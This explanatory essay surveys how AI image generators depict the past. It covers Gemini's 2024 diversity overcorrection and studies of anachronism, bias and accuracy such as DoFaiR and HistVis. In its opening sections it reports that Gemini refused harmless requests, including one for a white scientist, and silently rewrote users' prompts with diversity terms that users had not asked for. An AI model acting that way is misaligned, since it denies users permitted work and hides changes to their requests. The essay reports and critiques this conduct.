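Google first said that Gemini was "missing the mark" on historical depictions and that it was working on improvements. On 22 February it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it published a fuller explanation the next day. In early March, co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that Google had "definitely messed up", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in Fortune. Gemini still could not generate pictures of people in May.

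In tests from April 2024, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found that Meta's image generator made errors similar to Gemini's in pictures of the Founding Fathers. It also found that the words "a group of" could lead DALL-E 3 to add wording about diversity.

### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search engine, gave two causes in the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world might want that when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and began refusing harmless prompts.

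The first cause explains the images of the Founding Fathers, and the second explains the missing White scientist. Raghavan also said the feature used the image model Imagen 2, but some later accounts, including *Beyond Overcorrection*, name Imagen 3.

Raghavan didn't say how Google had done the tuning. Google could have trained the image model on a wider range of people, instructed a language model to rewrite prompts, or both. Many outsiders concluded that Gemini rewrote prompts. Ars Technica reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", much as OpenAI's system had done since 2022.

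There was some evidence that Gemini added words to users' prompts. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends, reproduces a request for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini refused to draw them but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had mentioned none. Users also reported that the unfinished-sign trick revealed words Gemini had added, such as "black african" in a request for a medieval English king.

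In the Fairchild exchange, Gemini responded as if the words were already in the request, as one would expect if hidden instructions had put them there. It wasn't explaining its own workings, which chatbots do unreliably. The sign trick is stronger evidence, since image models of that time rarely wrote coherent text that wasn't in their prompt. Together these clues make it very likely that Gemini's prompts were rewritten, but they don't show what instructions Google used or whether it had also changed the image model.

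### When "unstated" does not mean "open"

OpenAI's 2022 rule, and probably Google's, checked whether the prompt stated a person's race or gender. If it didn't, the system chose one:

race not stated → vary race

This works for "a firefighter" but fails for "the crew of Apollo 11". Neither prompt contains a word for race, but the second refers to three particular men. A safer rule would need another condition:

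race not stated, and not settled by anything else in the prompt → vary race

The second condition is much harder to check. A program can find words such as "Black" or "woman" by searching the prompt, but it needs knowledge of the world to recognise what a name, date or office implies.

*Beyond Overcorrection* distinguishes several ways a prompt can settle such a detail without stating it. The meaning of a word may settle it, as with "actress". An institution's rules may settle it, since only a man can become pope. The historical record may also settle it, since no woman has been president of the United States. The researchers could check some of these facts in Wikidata, a public database. When they queried it for the kings of France, for example, every result was male.

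Some historical prompts leave race partly open. The German army of 1943 included some soldiers who weren't white, among them Indian and Arab volunteers, so one picture of such a soldier isn't necessarily false. But Gemini's four pictures got the proportions wrong by making women and people of colour look common in that army.

Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, wrote in The Spectator that Gemini drew historical Chinese kings as Asian men, but that the top results for "an English king" included a woman and a black man. The simple explanation, that Gemini varied race whenever a prompt didn't state it, doesn't account for this difference, because both prompts name a country in the same way. Perhaps the language model treated "Chinese" as an ethnicity and "English" as only a nationality. Google's instructions may also have treated white people differently from others. Raghavan's explanation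 doesn't settle the question, although he wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any group.

### DoFaiR: the cost in historical accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diversity interventions make historical pictures less accurate. The paper tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 because Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 pairs, each matching a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. Of these, 600 test race and 156 test gender.

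To build the dataset, researchers had GPT-4o list famous events from different periods and cultures, along with the kinds of people involved in each. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about those people. GPT-4o used these passages to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

In each test prompt, the researchers asked for the faces of representative people from the group. They compared this plain prompt with two versions that encouraged diversity. One added that the people should be "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other that anyone could have the role regardless of gender, skin colour or race. A classifier called FairFace found the faces in each picture and sorted them into two genders and seven racial groups.

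One score was the accuracy of the groups present. For each of the seven racial groups, the program checked whether its presence or absence in the picture matched the record, and it did the same for the two genders. Another score measured excess diversity:

excess diversity = (groups in the picture − groups in the record) / all possible groups

If everyone at an event belonged to one racial group and the picture shows three, the excess is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. A score of 0 means that the picture shows the right number of groups, but not necessarily the right groups.

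Wan and colleagues report that the interventions reduced factual accuracy by 11.03% on average and increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66%, both in relative terms. For DALL-E 3, accuracy about which groups were present fell by about eight percentage points for both race and gender.

The 181.66% figure averages two increases in DALL-E 3's excess diversity, about 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender increase looks so large mainly because the starting value was small. Excess diversity rose from 19% to 30% for race and from 5% to 21% for gender. For race, this means the average picture went from about 1.3 racial groups too many to about 2.1.

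Increasing diversity often made pictures less accurate, but not always. In the race tests, the interventions increased diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest of those cases, the images made from the plain prompt may have left out people who were really there.

DALL-E 3 produced too many racial groups from the plain prompt, even before the intervention. One likely reason is that the researchers used DALL-E 3's default settings, under which a language model rewrites every prompt. OpenAI's own diversity instructions may therefore have affected the plain prompts too, in which case the experiment would show the harm from adding a second intervention to OpenAI's. FairFace's mistakes could also add groups to the count, especially when it misclassifies one face in a crowd.

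The gender results are less reliable than those for race. They come from fewer cases, and for one of the two interventions, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical published scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors while keeping the intervention. They first had a language model reason step by step before it wrote the prompt for DALL-E 3. In some cases, the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, but still followed the diversity instruction and included women in its plan.

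Their alternative, Fact-Augmented Intervention, instructs the language model to identify who was present and add this information to the prompt. In one version the model writes out facts from its training, and in the other it uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows results for DALL-E 3, averaged over the two diversity phrases.

| Prompt | Groups correct, race | Excess diversity, race | Groups correct, gender | Excess diversity, gender |
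|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With a diversity phrase | 56.5% | 29.7% | 70.7% | 21.2% |
| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 22.3% | 70.9% | 22.5% |
| Phrase and facts from the model's memory | 63.5% | 24.1% | 79.2% | 7.1% |
| Phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 14.7% | 78.4% | 4.7% |

Retrieving facts worked best for race and removed nearly all the damage for gender. Step-by-step reasoning helped with race about as much as recalling facts from memory did, but it barely helped with gender. A language model evidently needs an explicit instruction to follow the facts, even when it can recall them.

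The comparison favours the Wikipedia version, because the researchers had created the answer key with the same kind of Wikipedia search. A misleading passage could therefore put the same mistake in both the answer key and the prompt. The method also needs an image model that can follow long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 couldn't produce meaningful pictures from them.

*Beyond Overcorrection* got a similar result without looking anything up. It had the language model Llama 3 fill in the gender and descent of, say, a pope or a farmer several times, and used the majority answer. Adding those attributes to the prompt made Stable Diffusion 3.5's images more varied where variety was appropriate and more accurate where it wasn't. Choosing attributes at random also increased variety, but it did so even for subjects like the pope, where variety wasn't appropriate.

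### Arguments for and against the interventions

Some critics objected to having a general rule at all. *Google's mistake with Gemini* (mathbabe, 2024) argues that fairness depends on context and that Google's real mistake was to think it could apply fairness "at scale". The history of the DALL-E rules supports this. For the prompt "a firefighter", world population, equal shares and a country's workforce are all defensible targets. None of them gives a correct picture of Apollo 11. But a model without a diversity rule also applies one set of defaults to everyone, so leaving the rule out doesn't avoid the problem.

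Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford objected to OpenAI's 2022 change for a different reason, calling it "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticised the secrecy, which made it hard for the public to judge how biased the model still was.

Others accused Google of bias. A column excerpted by OODA Loop called the blunder understandable, because developers have good reason to prevent a model from drawing every doctor as white or Asian. But it said the insistence on diversity "ran in only one direction", since Gemini would draw groups entirely of people of colour. This is harder to excuse as an oversight, because a rule that merely failed to account for history would have varied Chinese kings as well as English ones, and wouldn't have blocked requests for a white scientist.

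Defenders argued that the maker of a global product has to guess what its users want. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom that person expects to see, so showing several different people makes it more likely that the user will find a suitable picture. The argument is convincing for a prompt like "someone walking a dog", where the user can pick one picture and ignore the rest, but not for one about the Founding Fathers, where only one kind of picture is accurate.

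The Daily Maverick columnist noted that image generators had been producing racist pictures of Black people for some time, but no major company had apologised and stopped generating people altogether in response. Google did both within weeks when the complaints were about white people. This suggests that public outrage is a poor guide to which errors are most common or most harmful, though it doesn't excuse Gemini's errors. Another defender argued in TIME that Google had failed to think through how people would foreseeably use the product, and that work on ethical AI was not to blame.

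*Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a more radical defence by questioning whether historical accuracy should always take priority. It cites the musical *Hamilton*, which audiences loved and in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers, and concludes that there may be no clear line between prompts that should produce diverse images and prompts that shouldn't. But people who see *Hamilton* know that the casting is deliberate, whereas Gemini's users asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers and weren't told that the system had changed the figures' race.

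Shaw and colleagues also tested how people respond to this kind of rewriting. They asked 29 people recruited through a university to make collages of subjects such as "a Syrian refugee" or "the signing of the Declaration of Independence". One of the four tools rewrote prompts with the diversity instruction that users had extracted from DALL-E 3. Participants felt less in control with this tool than with one that didn't change their prompts. They were also slightly less likely to give diversity as a reason for choosing a picture. One participant said the people in its pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if someone had "slapped" them into the wrong period.

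Another tool offered competing interpretations of the subject, each with a reason drawn from Wikipedia. Participants using it cited diversity as a reason for 48% of the pictures they added, compared with 28% for the tool that rewrote prompts without explanation. When one participant asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, the tool suggested Haiti's declaration, and the participant realised that many countries have one. The sample was small, and everyone used the plain tool first, which may have affected the comparison with it. Still, participants seemed to object more to unexplained changes that made no historical sense than to diversity itself.

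### Current policies and tests

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's new image generator drew a wider mix of people than DALL-E 3 when the prompt didn't describe them, though the results still leaned towards the usual defaults. The addendum also has a section called "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias", which the programmer Simon Willison thought was inspired by Gemini's early mistakes. So by March 2025 OpenAI was checking for too little variety when the prompt didn't describe people, and for variety that didn't fit the prompt.

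OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, reports results for sexual content, violence, extremism and other categories of harm, but none for the range of people shown or for historical accuracy. The company may still test these privately. In principle, the web-search mode that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 could look up the crew of Apollo 11, much as Fact-Augmented Intervention does, but the company hasn't published a test of this.

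Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3 Pro Image doesn't include any rule for when Gemini should vary the people in a picture. Google DeepMind says there that it evaluates the model on "representation", but it doesn't give results or explain what it counts as good representation. It also warns that the model's knowledge of the world is "extensive but not infallible".

*Beyond Overcorrection*, published in July 2025, provides the best evidence on whether the fault has returned. It used 60 short descriptions of people, 20 of which left race and gender open, and generated 100 pictures for each. Nearly all the models, including Google's Imagen 3, DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, rarely added people who didn't fit the description. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which showed the widest range of people but was also the most likely to include ones who didn't fit.

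So Gemini's fault had become uncommon by mid-2025 but hadn't disappeared. The test was small and mostly used general descriptions such as "samurai" or "medieval European peasant", whereas many of Gemini's best-known errors involved specific events and people. Nobody appears to have published DoFaiR results for the image systems of 2026.

Such a test would also need to separate the effects of a diversity rule from the model's ordinary mistakes. *Synthetic History* (2025) found that image models misjudge who took part in past activities even when nobody asked for diversity, so a wrong face in a historical picture doesn't prove that a diversity rule caused it.

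## What do image models get wrong about the past by default?

*Synthetic History* tested three open image models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, with plain prompts and no hidden diversity instruction, so no such instruction caused the wrong faces in the results. The 30,000 pictures, collected as HistVis, show what these models invent about the past when nobody specifies whom or what to include.

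Every prompt has the form "a person [activity] in the [period]". The 100 activities, such as listening to music, ironing clothes and praying, come from 20 areas of life. People have done most of them for centuries, so the researchers could keep the activity fixed and see what changed with the date. The ten periods are the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades: the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Each model generated ten images for every combination, or 1,000 per period. The prompts name no country, event or famous person, so the model has to fill in almost the whole scene.

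### Old scenes in old styles

To identify each picture's style, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,400 images from WikiArt, an online art collection. It sorts pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and was right about 89% of the time on images it hadn't seen. A colour measure then separates monochrome photographs from the rest. The score for a model and period is the share of the most common style:

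style dominance = max over s of P(s | model, period)

Here P(s | model, period) is the share of pictures in style s. With six styles, the score ranges from about 0.17, when all are equally common, to 1, when every picture has the same style. The table gives the most common style and its score as a percentage. The last column covers a second set of SDXL pictures, made with "a photorealistic image" in the prompt and a separate negative prompt to discourage black and white.

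| Period | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, photorealism requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% | Engraving, 51% |
| 20th century | Photograph, 83% | Photograph, 66% | Illustration, 35% | Illustration, 82% |
| 1910s | Monochrome, 75% | Monochrome, 82% | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 78% |
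| 1930s | Monochrome, 77% | Monochrome, 79% | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 51% |
| 1950s | Monochrome, 50% | Monochrome, 54% | Monochrome, 66% | Illustration, 82% |
| 1990s | Photograph, 95% | Photograph, 96% | Illustration, 50% | Illustration, 56% |

The leads for illustrations in SDXL's images of the 20th century and for monochrome photographs in FLUX.1's images of the 1950s are too small to be reliable, given the classifier's errors. The other leads are clear. FLUX.1 mostly depicted "the 20th century" in colour but the century's early decades in monochrome, so for this model the phrase seems to mean the later part of the century.

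A style isn't a factual error, as *Synthetic History* acknowledges. Nobody could have photographed the 17th century, so an engraving is at least as reasonable as a photograph. But the user asked only for a person in the past, and the model also imitated the style of pictures from that time. The likely cause is that training pictures of a period were often made in that period, and their captions often omit the style because of reporting bias.

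Asking SDXL for photorealism barely changed its images of earlier centuries. In its images of the decades, the request mostly replaced monochrome photographs with paintings and illustrations, not colour photographs. This may be partly because people rarely call an ordinary photograph "photorealistic" but do use the word for paintings and digital art. Also, nearly all surviving photographs from the 1910s are monochrome, so a model that avoids monochrome has few photographs from the period to imitate. The researchers tried only this wording, on one model, so the result doesn't show that asking for "a colour photograph" would have failed too.

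### Headphones in the 18th century

Some generated pictures of the past contain objects that nobody had invented yet. Published examples include headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

The researchers checked 30,000 pictures for anachronisms in two stages. First, GPT-4o uses only the prompt to list objects that might wrongly appear and writes a yes-or-no question for each. For "a person listening to music in the 18th century", it might list audio devices and write a question about whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) then answer the questions about the image. An object counts as present if at least two answer yes.

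Two measures describe each object:

frequency = pictures that contain it / all pictures from that model for that period

severity = pictures that contain it / cases in which GPT-4o proposed it

If phone equipment appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures of the 18th century, its frequency is 1%. If GPT-4o proposed it for only those ten pictures, its severity is 1, the maximum.

Clothing was the most frequent anachronism, at about 2–5% of the anachronistic pictures, but its severity was low. The models dressed people wrongly only occasionally, in many kinds of scenes. Audio devices and ironing equipment were rarer but had high severity, meaning they nearly always appeared when GPT-4o had expected them. Stable Diffusion 3 made the most errors. The procedure flagged 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures. FLUX.1 made the second most errors, and SDXL made the fewest.

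A few prompts are likely to produce mistakes, such as "a person navigating using a device", but they can't explain a rate of 25%. Only two of the 100 activities mention a device, and together they account for 20 of a model's 1,000 pictures per period.

### How reliable is the 25%?

The researchers checked the procedure against people's judgments of 1,800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. Three people judged each picture, but only 2,040 of the 5,400 responses remained after the researchers removed unreliable participants, so at most 680 pictures can have kept all three judgments. The procedure agreed with the majority of the remaining responses 75% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone, 68% for Llama and 63% for Qwen.

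Agreement of 75% could be worse than that of a program that always answers "no", which would agree with people 80% of the time if they saw anachronisms in 20% of the pictures. It also leaves the total uncertain. Suppose the procedure flags 250 of 1,000 pictures and disagrees with people about 250. People could have seen anachronisms in anywhere from none of the pictures, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to 500, if every one is a miss. The published examples rule out zero, but 25% is still a rough estimate.

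The procedure also finds only the anachronisms that GPT-4o listed. A laptop in the 1930s is an obvious candidate, but the wrong window panes or buttons probably are not, so the true share of pictures with an anachronism could be much higher.

Later evidence supports the decision to use two stages. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) used an image model to insert a modern object, such as a drone or a traffic cone, into copies of 1,600 real photographs from 1870 to 1929. They asked 18 vision-language models whether the object was there, and separately whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. The table includes the three models that HistVis relied on. The first column requires a correct answer for both the original and the altered picture. The second covers only altered pictures in which the model had recognised the object.

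| Judge | Knew whether the object was there, range across eight countries | Recognised the object and called the scene inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79–92% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70–82% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88–96% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74–89% | 92% |
| People | 95–100% | 89% |

In most countries, Llama was the best of the models at detecting the objects, yet it usually accepted the scene anyway. HistVis avoids this weakness because its vision models only have to look for particular objects, such as headphones, rather than judge whether a scene fits its period. For the same reason, someone checking a historical picture with a chatbot will probably get better results by asking about particular objects than by asking whether the picture is accurate.

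The models were especially likely to accept ordinary objects that didn't belong to the period. On average, the 18 models correctly identified whether a traffic cone was present in 93% of cases but rejected only 20% of the scenes that had one. For helicopters, the figures were 96% and 60%. Park and colleagues also inserted objects that did belong to the period, and the four commercial models accepted 84–100% of those scenes, so they weren't simply reacting to signs of editing. Gemini's lead deserves some caution because Gemini models helped to choose and insert the objects, but it remained when the researchers used an OpenAI model for the insertion.

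### Why the activity may outweigh the century

*Synthetic History* suggests that the activity named in a prompt influences the models more than the historical setting does. For example, "listening to music" can lead a model to draw headphones even when the prompt says "18th century." This explanation is an inference from the pictures, since the researchers didn't examine or change the training data.

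A small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose that 80% of the training pictures for "listening to music" show headphones, so the odds are 4 to 1. Suppose also that the words "18th century" are ten times rarer in the captions of pictures with headphones than in other captions. If the model treats the two parts of the prompt as separate evidence, then

odds of headphones = 4 × 1/10 = 0.4

which is a probability of about 29%. To bring headphones below one picture in a thousand, the words "18th century" would have to be about 4,000 times rarer in the captions of pictures with headphones.

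Web captions are unlikely to separate headphones clearly from the 18th century. A photograph of someone enjoying 18th-century music may well show headphones, and so may one of a museum visitor with an audio guide. The captions of real 18th-century paintings, meanwhile, don't mention that there are no headphones. A person can rule headphones out just by knowing that they came later, but a model that learns from co-occurrence has to pick up the exclusion from many examples.

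The severity scores fit this explanation. Headphones and electric irons are closely tied to particular activities and appeared reliably in images of them, while wrong clothing was scattered. Replacing "listening to music" with "listening to a harpsichord" would test the explanation directly by showing whether the headphones disappear.

The style defaults may also affect how many anachronisms appear. SDXL, which drew most of its 17th- and 18th-century scenes as engravings, had the fewest. A model that imitates pictures from a period may also copy the objects in them. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the vision-language models may be worse at detecting a smartphone in an engraving.

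### Who appears in the past

Judging whether the models draw the right people requires knowing who did each activity in each period. No historical record covers 100 activities over five centuries, so *Synthetic History* used GPT-4o to estimate plausible gender and race percentages for each activity and period. The face classifier FairFace labelled the people in the pictures. For each group, the researchers subtracted GPT-4o's estimate from the share in the pictures, so a positive result means the model drew the group too often.

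FLUX.1 drew too many men compared with GPT-4o's estimates, even in scenes of cooking and dining, where GPT-4o estimated that most people were women until the 20th century. But it drew mostly women for education in the 17th and 18th centuries, when GPT-4o estimated that most of the people involved were men. All three models generally drew too many White people, though less so for the 21st century. In religion and agriculture, however, the share of non-White people sometimes rose sharply.

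The use of GPT-4o's estimates as a baseline limits what these results can show. The researchers compared the estimates with statistics from Our World in Data and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. But the comparison covered only education, agriculture and work from the 19th century onwards, and it was made by continent because the statistics don't include race. The estimates of race, and all estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries, have no comparable support.

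The question given to GPT-4o also didn't specify a place. Most people who ploughed fields in the 17th century lived in Asia, but nearly all of those in France were white. Whether an image model draws "too many" white farmers therefore depends on whether GPT-4o's estimate was for the whole world or for a country like France. GPT-4o may also have learned some of the same stereotypes as the image models, in which case the comparison would not reveal them.

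FairFace adds some errors because it is trained to classify photographs of faces, and many of the HistVis pictures are engravings or paintings. A second classifier gave the same gender for 96% of a sample and the same race for 91%, though both could make the same mistakes. The large differences in gender, such as the men in the kitchen, are therefore more believable than the results for race. The DoFaiR benchmark covers particular events with known participants, so it has more reliable answers to check images against.

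### Dated maps and Doric columns

HistVis covers ordinary life, where many different pictures could be right. Other studies have tested things with a more definite appearance. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) used prompts with dates, such as "a map of Europe in 1938" or one for the Berlin Wall on a given day in 1983, and prompts about seasons and the ages of animals. Two people judged 500 pictures from four Stable Diffusion models and FLUX.1-dev.

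No model got the effect of time right in more than 75% of pictures in any category, and the lowest score for maps was 15%. Better-looking pictures weren't more accurate. FLUX.1-dev produced images without visible flaws in 87% of cases but got the effect of time right in only 38%, compared with 46% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each combination of the five models and five categories had only about 20 pictures, so small differences mean little. The annotators weren't historians, although they had reference pictures for most categories.

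For *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026), Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues had two architectural historians judge the accuracy of 600 pictures of buildings and ornaments. The pictures came from Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Midjourney and Microsoft's image generator, as they were in January 2025. On average, 42% were accurate. Imagen 3 scored highest, at 52%, and Microsoft's generator lowest, at 32%, though the differences between products weren't statistically significant.

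The capitals of Greek columns show the problem most clearly. A Doric capital is plain, an Ionic one has scrolls, and a Corinthian one has carved acanthus leaves. The generators drew Corinthian capitals correctly 95% of the time but the other two only 5% of the time, often adding Corinthian leaves where they didn't belong. There were only 20 pictures of each type, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A generator that draws ornate capitals by default can get Corinthian ones right without distinguishing between the three types.

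The historians saw the same excess in windows, arches and carvings. The generators also confused medieval styles with their 19th-century revivals. Few viewers would notice this anachronism, because a Gothic Revival church is meant to look medieval. Magrill and colleagues wonder whether captions distinguish such similar forms well enough. If captions label both kinds of church just "Gothic", a model can't learn the difference from them.

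### Neanderthals with thatched roofs

Archaeologists also judge a picture by whether it reflects current scholarship or ideas that researchers have abandoned. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, tested this with Neanderthals, whom scholars once described as brutish and now credit with complex tools and behaviour. DALL-E 3 drew 100 pictures of "a day in the life of a neandertal" and 100 more with the added words "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". The researchers then repeated both sets with a request not to revise the prompt.

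The people in the pictures resembled drawings from the early 20th century. They were slightly stooped and hairy, with brow ridges too heavy and skulls too low even for Neanderthals. Muscular men stood in the foreground, and a child appeared only in a picture from the "expert" prompt. The same pictures also showed thatched houses with ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, which came tens of thousands of years later.

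Asking for expert knowledge helped somewhat when DALL-E 3 could revise the prompt. The Neanderthals in those images had less body hair and more plausible faces. One revised prompt specified animal-hide clothes, a heavy brow ridge and mammoths in the distance, so the language model evidently added some relevant facts along with the clichés.

Magnani and Clindaniel also estimated the age of the ideas in the pictures. They used CLIP to compare them with 2,063 scholarly abstracts published between 1923 and 2023. For each set, they averaged the 20 years whose abstracts were closest. The averages fell in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the pictures, the early 1970s for the revised prompts, and the early 1960s for descriptions by GPT-3.5. For pictures made without the "expert" phrase, prompt revision moved the average about two years earlier, from 1987.4 to 1985.6.

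The dates are weaker evidence than the glass and metal. Even if a picture were closest to the 20 most recent years, the average would be only 2013.5. If closeness had nothing to do with the year of publication, the average would fall in the middle of the range, not far from the reported dates. The study also has no comparison with illustrations by modern archaeologists, which might score no better, since a painting can't look much like an abstract about ancient DNA.

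The researchers suspect that access is part of the cause, because older work is out of copyright while much recent research is behind paywalls. This is plausible for the language model that revises the prompts, but an image model probably learns what Neanderthals look like more from museum displays, cartoons and book covers than from journals. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Rewriting History With Outdated Neanderthal Facts* reports Magnani's caution that the project began in 2023 and might give different results if repeated today.

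### Models that look things up

Some newer systems search the web before they draw. *Gen-Searcher* (March 2026) reported that only a few commercial models, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, could do this, and that they retrieved text but no reference pictures. Text can establish that a Doric capital has no leaves, but it helps less with the cut of a coat, because a short written description may leave out details that a picture has to show.

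In *ToolArtist*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reasons about what information it lacks, searches for text or pictures, and draws when it has enough. It can then inspect its picture, search again and draw a corrected version. The researchers first trained it on 7,132 examples of this process and then rewarded it for good results. In the part of the reward that scores the finished picture, factual correctness counts for 40% and aesthetics for only 10%.

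ToolArtist was tested on the humanities part of WorldGenBench, which has 732 prompts about 244 countries and regions, each with a checklist of what the picture should show. It did better than open models that don't search, and better than systems that search according to a fixed plan or use a separate model to draw. This suggests that looking things up helps with historical and cultural scenes. But the checklists are a poor test for unexpected objects, such as a plastic bucket in a historical scene, because a picture could contain one and still include every item on the list.

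*Qwen-Image-Bench* has a similar limitation. One of its questions is whether a picture accurately reflects the "iconic elements" of a period, including its technology, clothing and architecture. A Victorian street with fog, top hats and a horse-drawn cab would score well, even if the shop windows dated from a century later. The question could also reward the clichés that prompt revision adds.

According to *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a system that searches for reference pictures faces the harder part after the search, when it has to tell the right subject from similar ones and isolate a clean picture. A search for a street in 1650 might return film stills, re-enactments and generated pictures, all of which could look more convincing than an engraving from the time.

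*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models draw facts correctly when the prompt only implies them, and found notable failures across existing models. The test isn't specific to history, and on a validation set its automatic judge missed about a fifth of the errors that people had marked. There don't seem to be any HistVis results for GPT-Image-2.5 or Gemini 3 Pro Image, so we don't know how often these models still produce anachronisms such as headphones in the 18th century.

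### Can viewers tell?

False details matter more if viewers think the picture is a real photograph or painting. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das found that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

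*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025) found that people did best with images of humans and worst with natural and urban landscapes. This is a problem for history, where old streets and lost buildings are obvious subjects to generate.

Art students don't seem to do much better. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high school students in visual arts courses saw six generated and six human-made works and recognised exactly half of the generated ones. Many relied on distorted anatomy or overly smooth surfaces, which didn't help with high-quality pictures. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said in July 2026 that signs such as distorted fingers had largely disappeared. Training can still help with faces. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that teaching people which cues to look for nearly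 doubled their accuracy.

People can know that a picture is AI-generated and still miss what is wrong with it. A teacher who generates a picture of a Greek temple for a lesson may not notice that the Doric columns have Corinthian leaves, and an "AI-generated" label would not identify the mistake. For this reason, Magrill and colleagues recommend caution in the classroom as well as visible labels. As an exercise, a teacher could give students several generated versions of one scene and ask them to find out when each object first appeared in history. Details that change between versions are clearly invented, but those that stay the same also need checking, because they may only be the model's defaults.

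Image models often render a scene set in the 1930s as a monochrome photograph, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. This is a particular problem for newspapers and documentary makers, because viewers are used to treating such pictures as records and can mistake an invented scene for evidence. Editors can reduce the risk by choosing a style that nobody would mistake for an archive photograph and by stating in the caption which details have a source. Archives that use vision-language models to screen their collections also need to choose those models carefully, because some of the models in *AnachroBench* readily accepted a modern object they had already recognised.

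The effect on public memory is harder to establish, because none of these studies measured what viewers came to believe about the past. The concern is still reasonable, because a model's default appears in pictures for everyone who asks for the same kind of scene, while a wrong illustration in a book misleads only that book's readers. Magrill and colleagues warn that such pictures may enter search results and distort the set of images people learn architectural history from. Later models trained on these pictures could also repeat their errors, such as thatched Neanderthal houses.

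## What should a system do with what the prompt leaves open?

An image system can't leave a nurse's sex or the shape of a window blank, so it follows some rule to fill them in, even if no one wrote that rule down. It can show the most likely case, match real frequencies, spread its outputs evenly, follow what the user probably meant, or ask the user.

### The case for each rule, and what breaks it

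Drawing the most likely case gives each picture the best chance of being right. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a country are women, and a user wants a picture that resembles a particular nurse but doesn't mention the nurse's sex. A system that always draws a woman gets the sex right 90% of the time. A system that draws women 90% of the time and men 10% of the time gets it right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But always drawing the most likely case removes male nurses from the output, and would do so even if men made up 49% of nurses.

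Matching real frequencies keeps smaller groups visible, but someone has to choose which frequencies to match. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of chief executives in the United States, where women hold 33.0% of those jobs and make up 49.8% of residents. They argue that job statistics partly record barriers to entry and discrimination, so anyone who uses them as a target needs a reason to reproduce those results. For an invented person in a present-day setting, they prefer to match the resident population, with equal weight for each person, though they allow that a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction may need a different target. They tested language models that write about characters, and six of these made 77–100% of American chief executives women, which is above both figures. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's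 error always favours men.

An even spread needs no statistics and doesn't carry past discrimination into new pictures. It may also affect what viewers believe. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four survey experiments using sets of six generated pictures. People who saw a varied set gave less biased answers than people who saw no pictures, though the experiments measured only their immediate answers. But the result of an even spread depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With four racial groups, one of them Asian, a quarter of the people shown would be Asian. If the developer splits that group into East, South-East and South Asian, the share rises to half.

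Following the user's probable intent makes sense because the picture is for the user, and the conversation often contains clues about what they want. But many users have nothing in mind for most details, and some have false expectations, such as that a typical American dairy farm keeps its cows on pasture.

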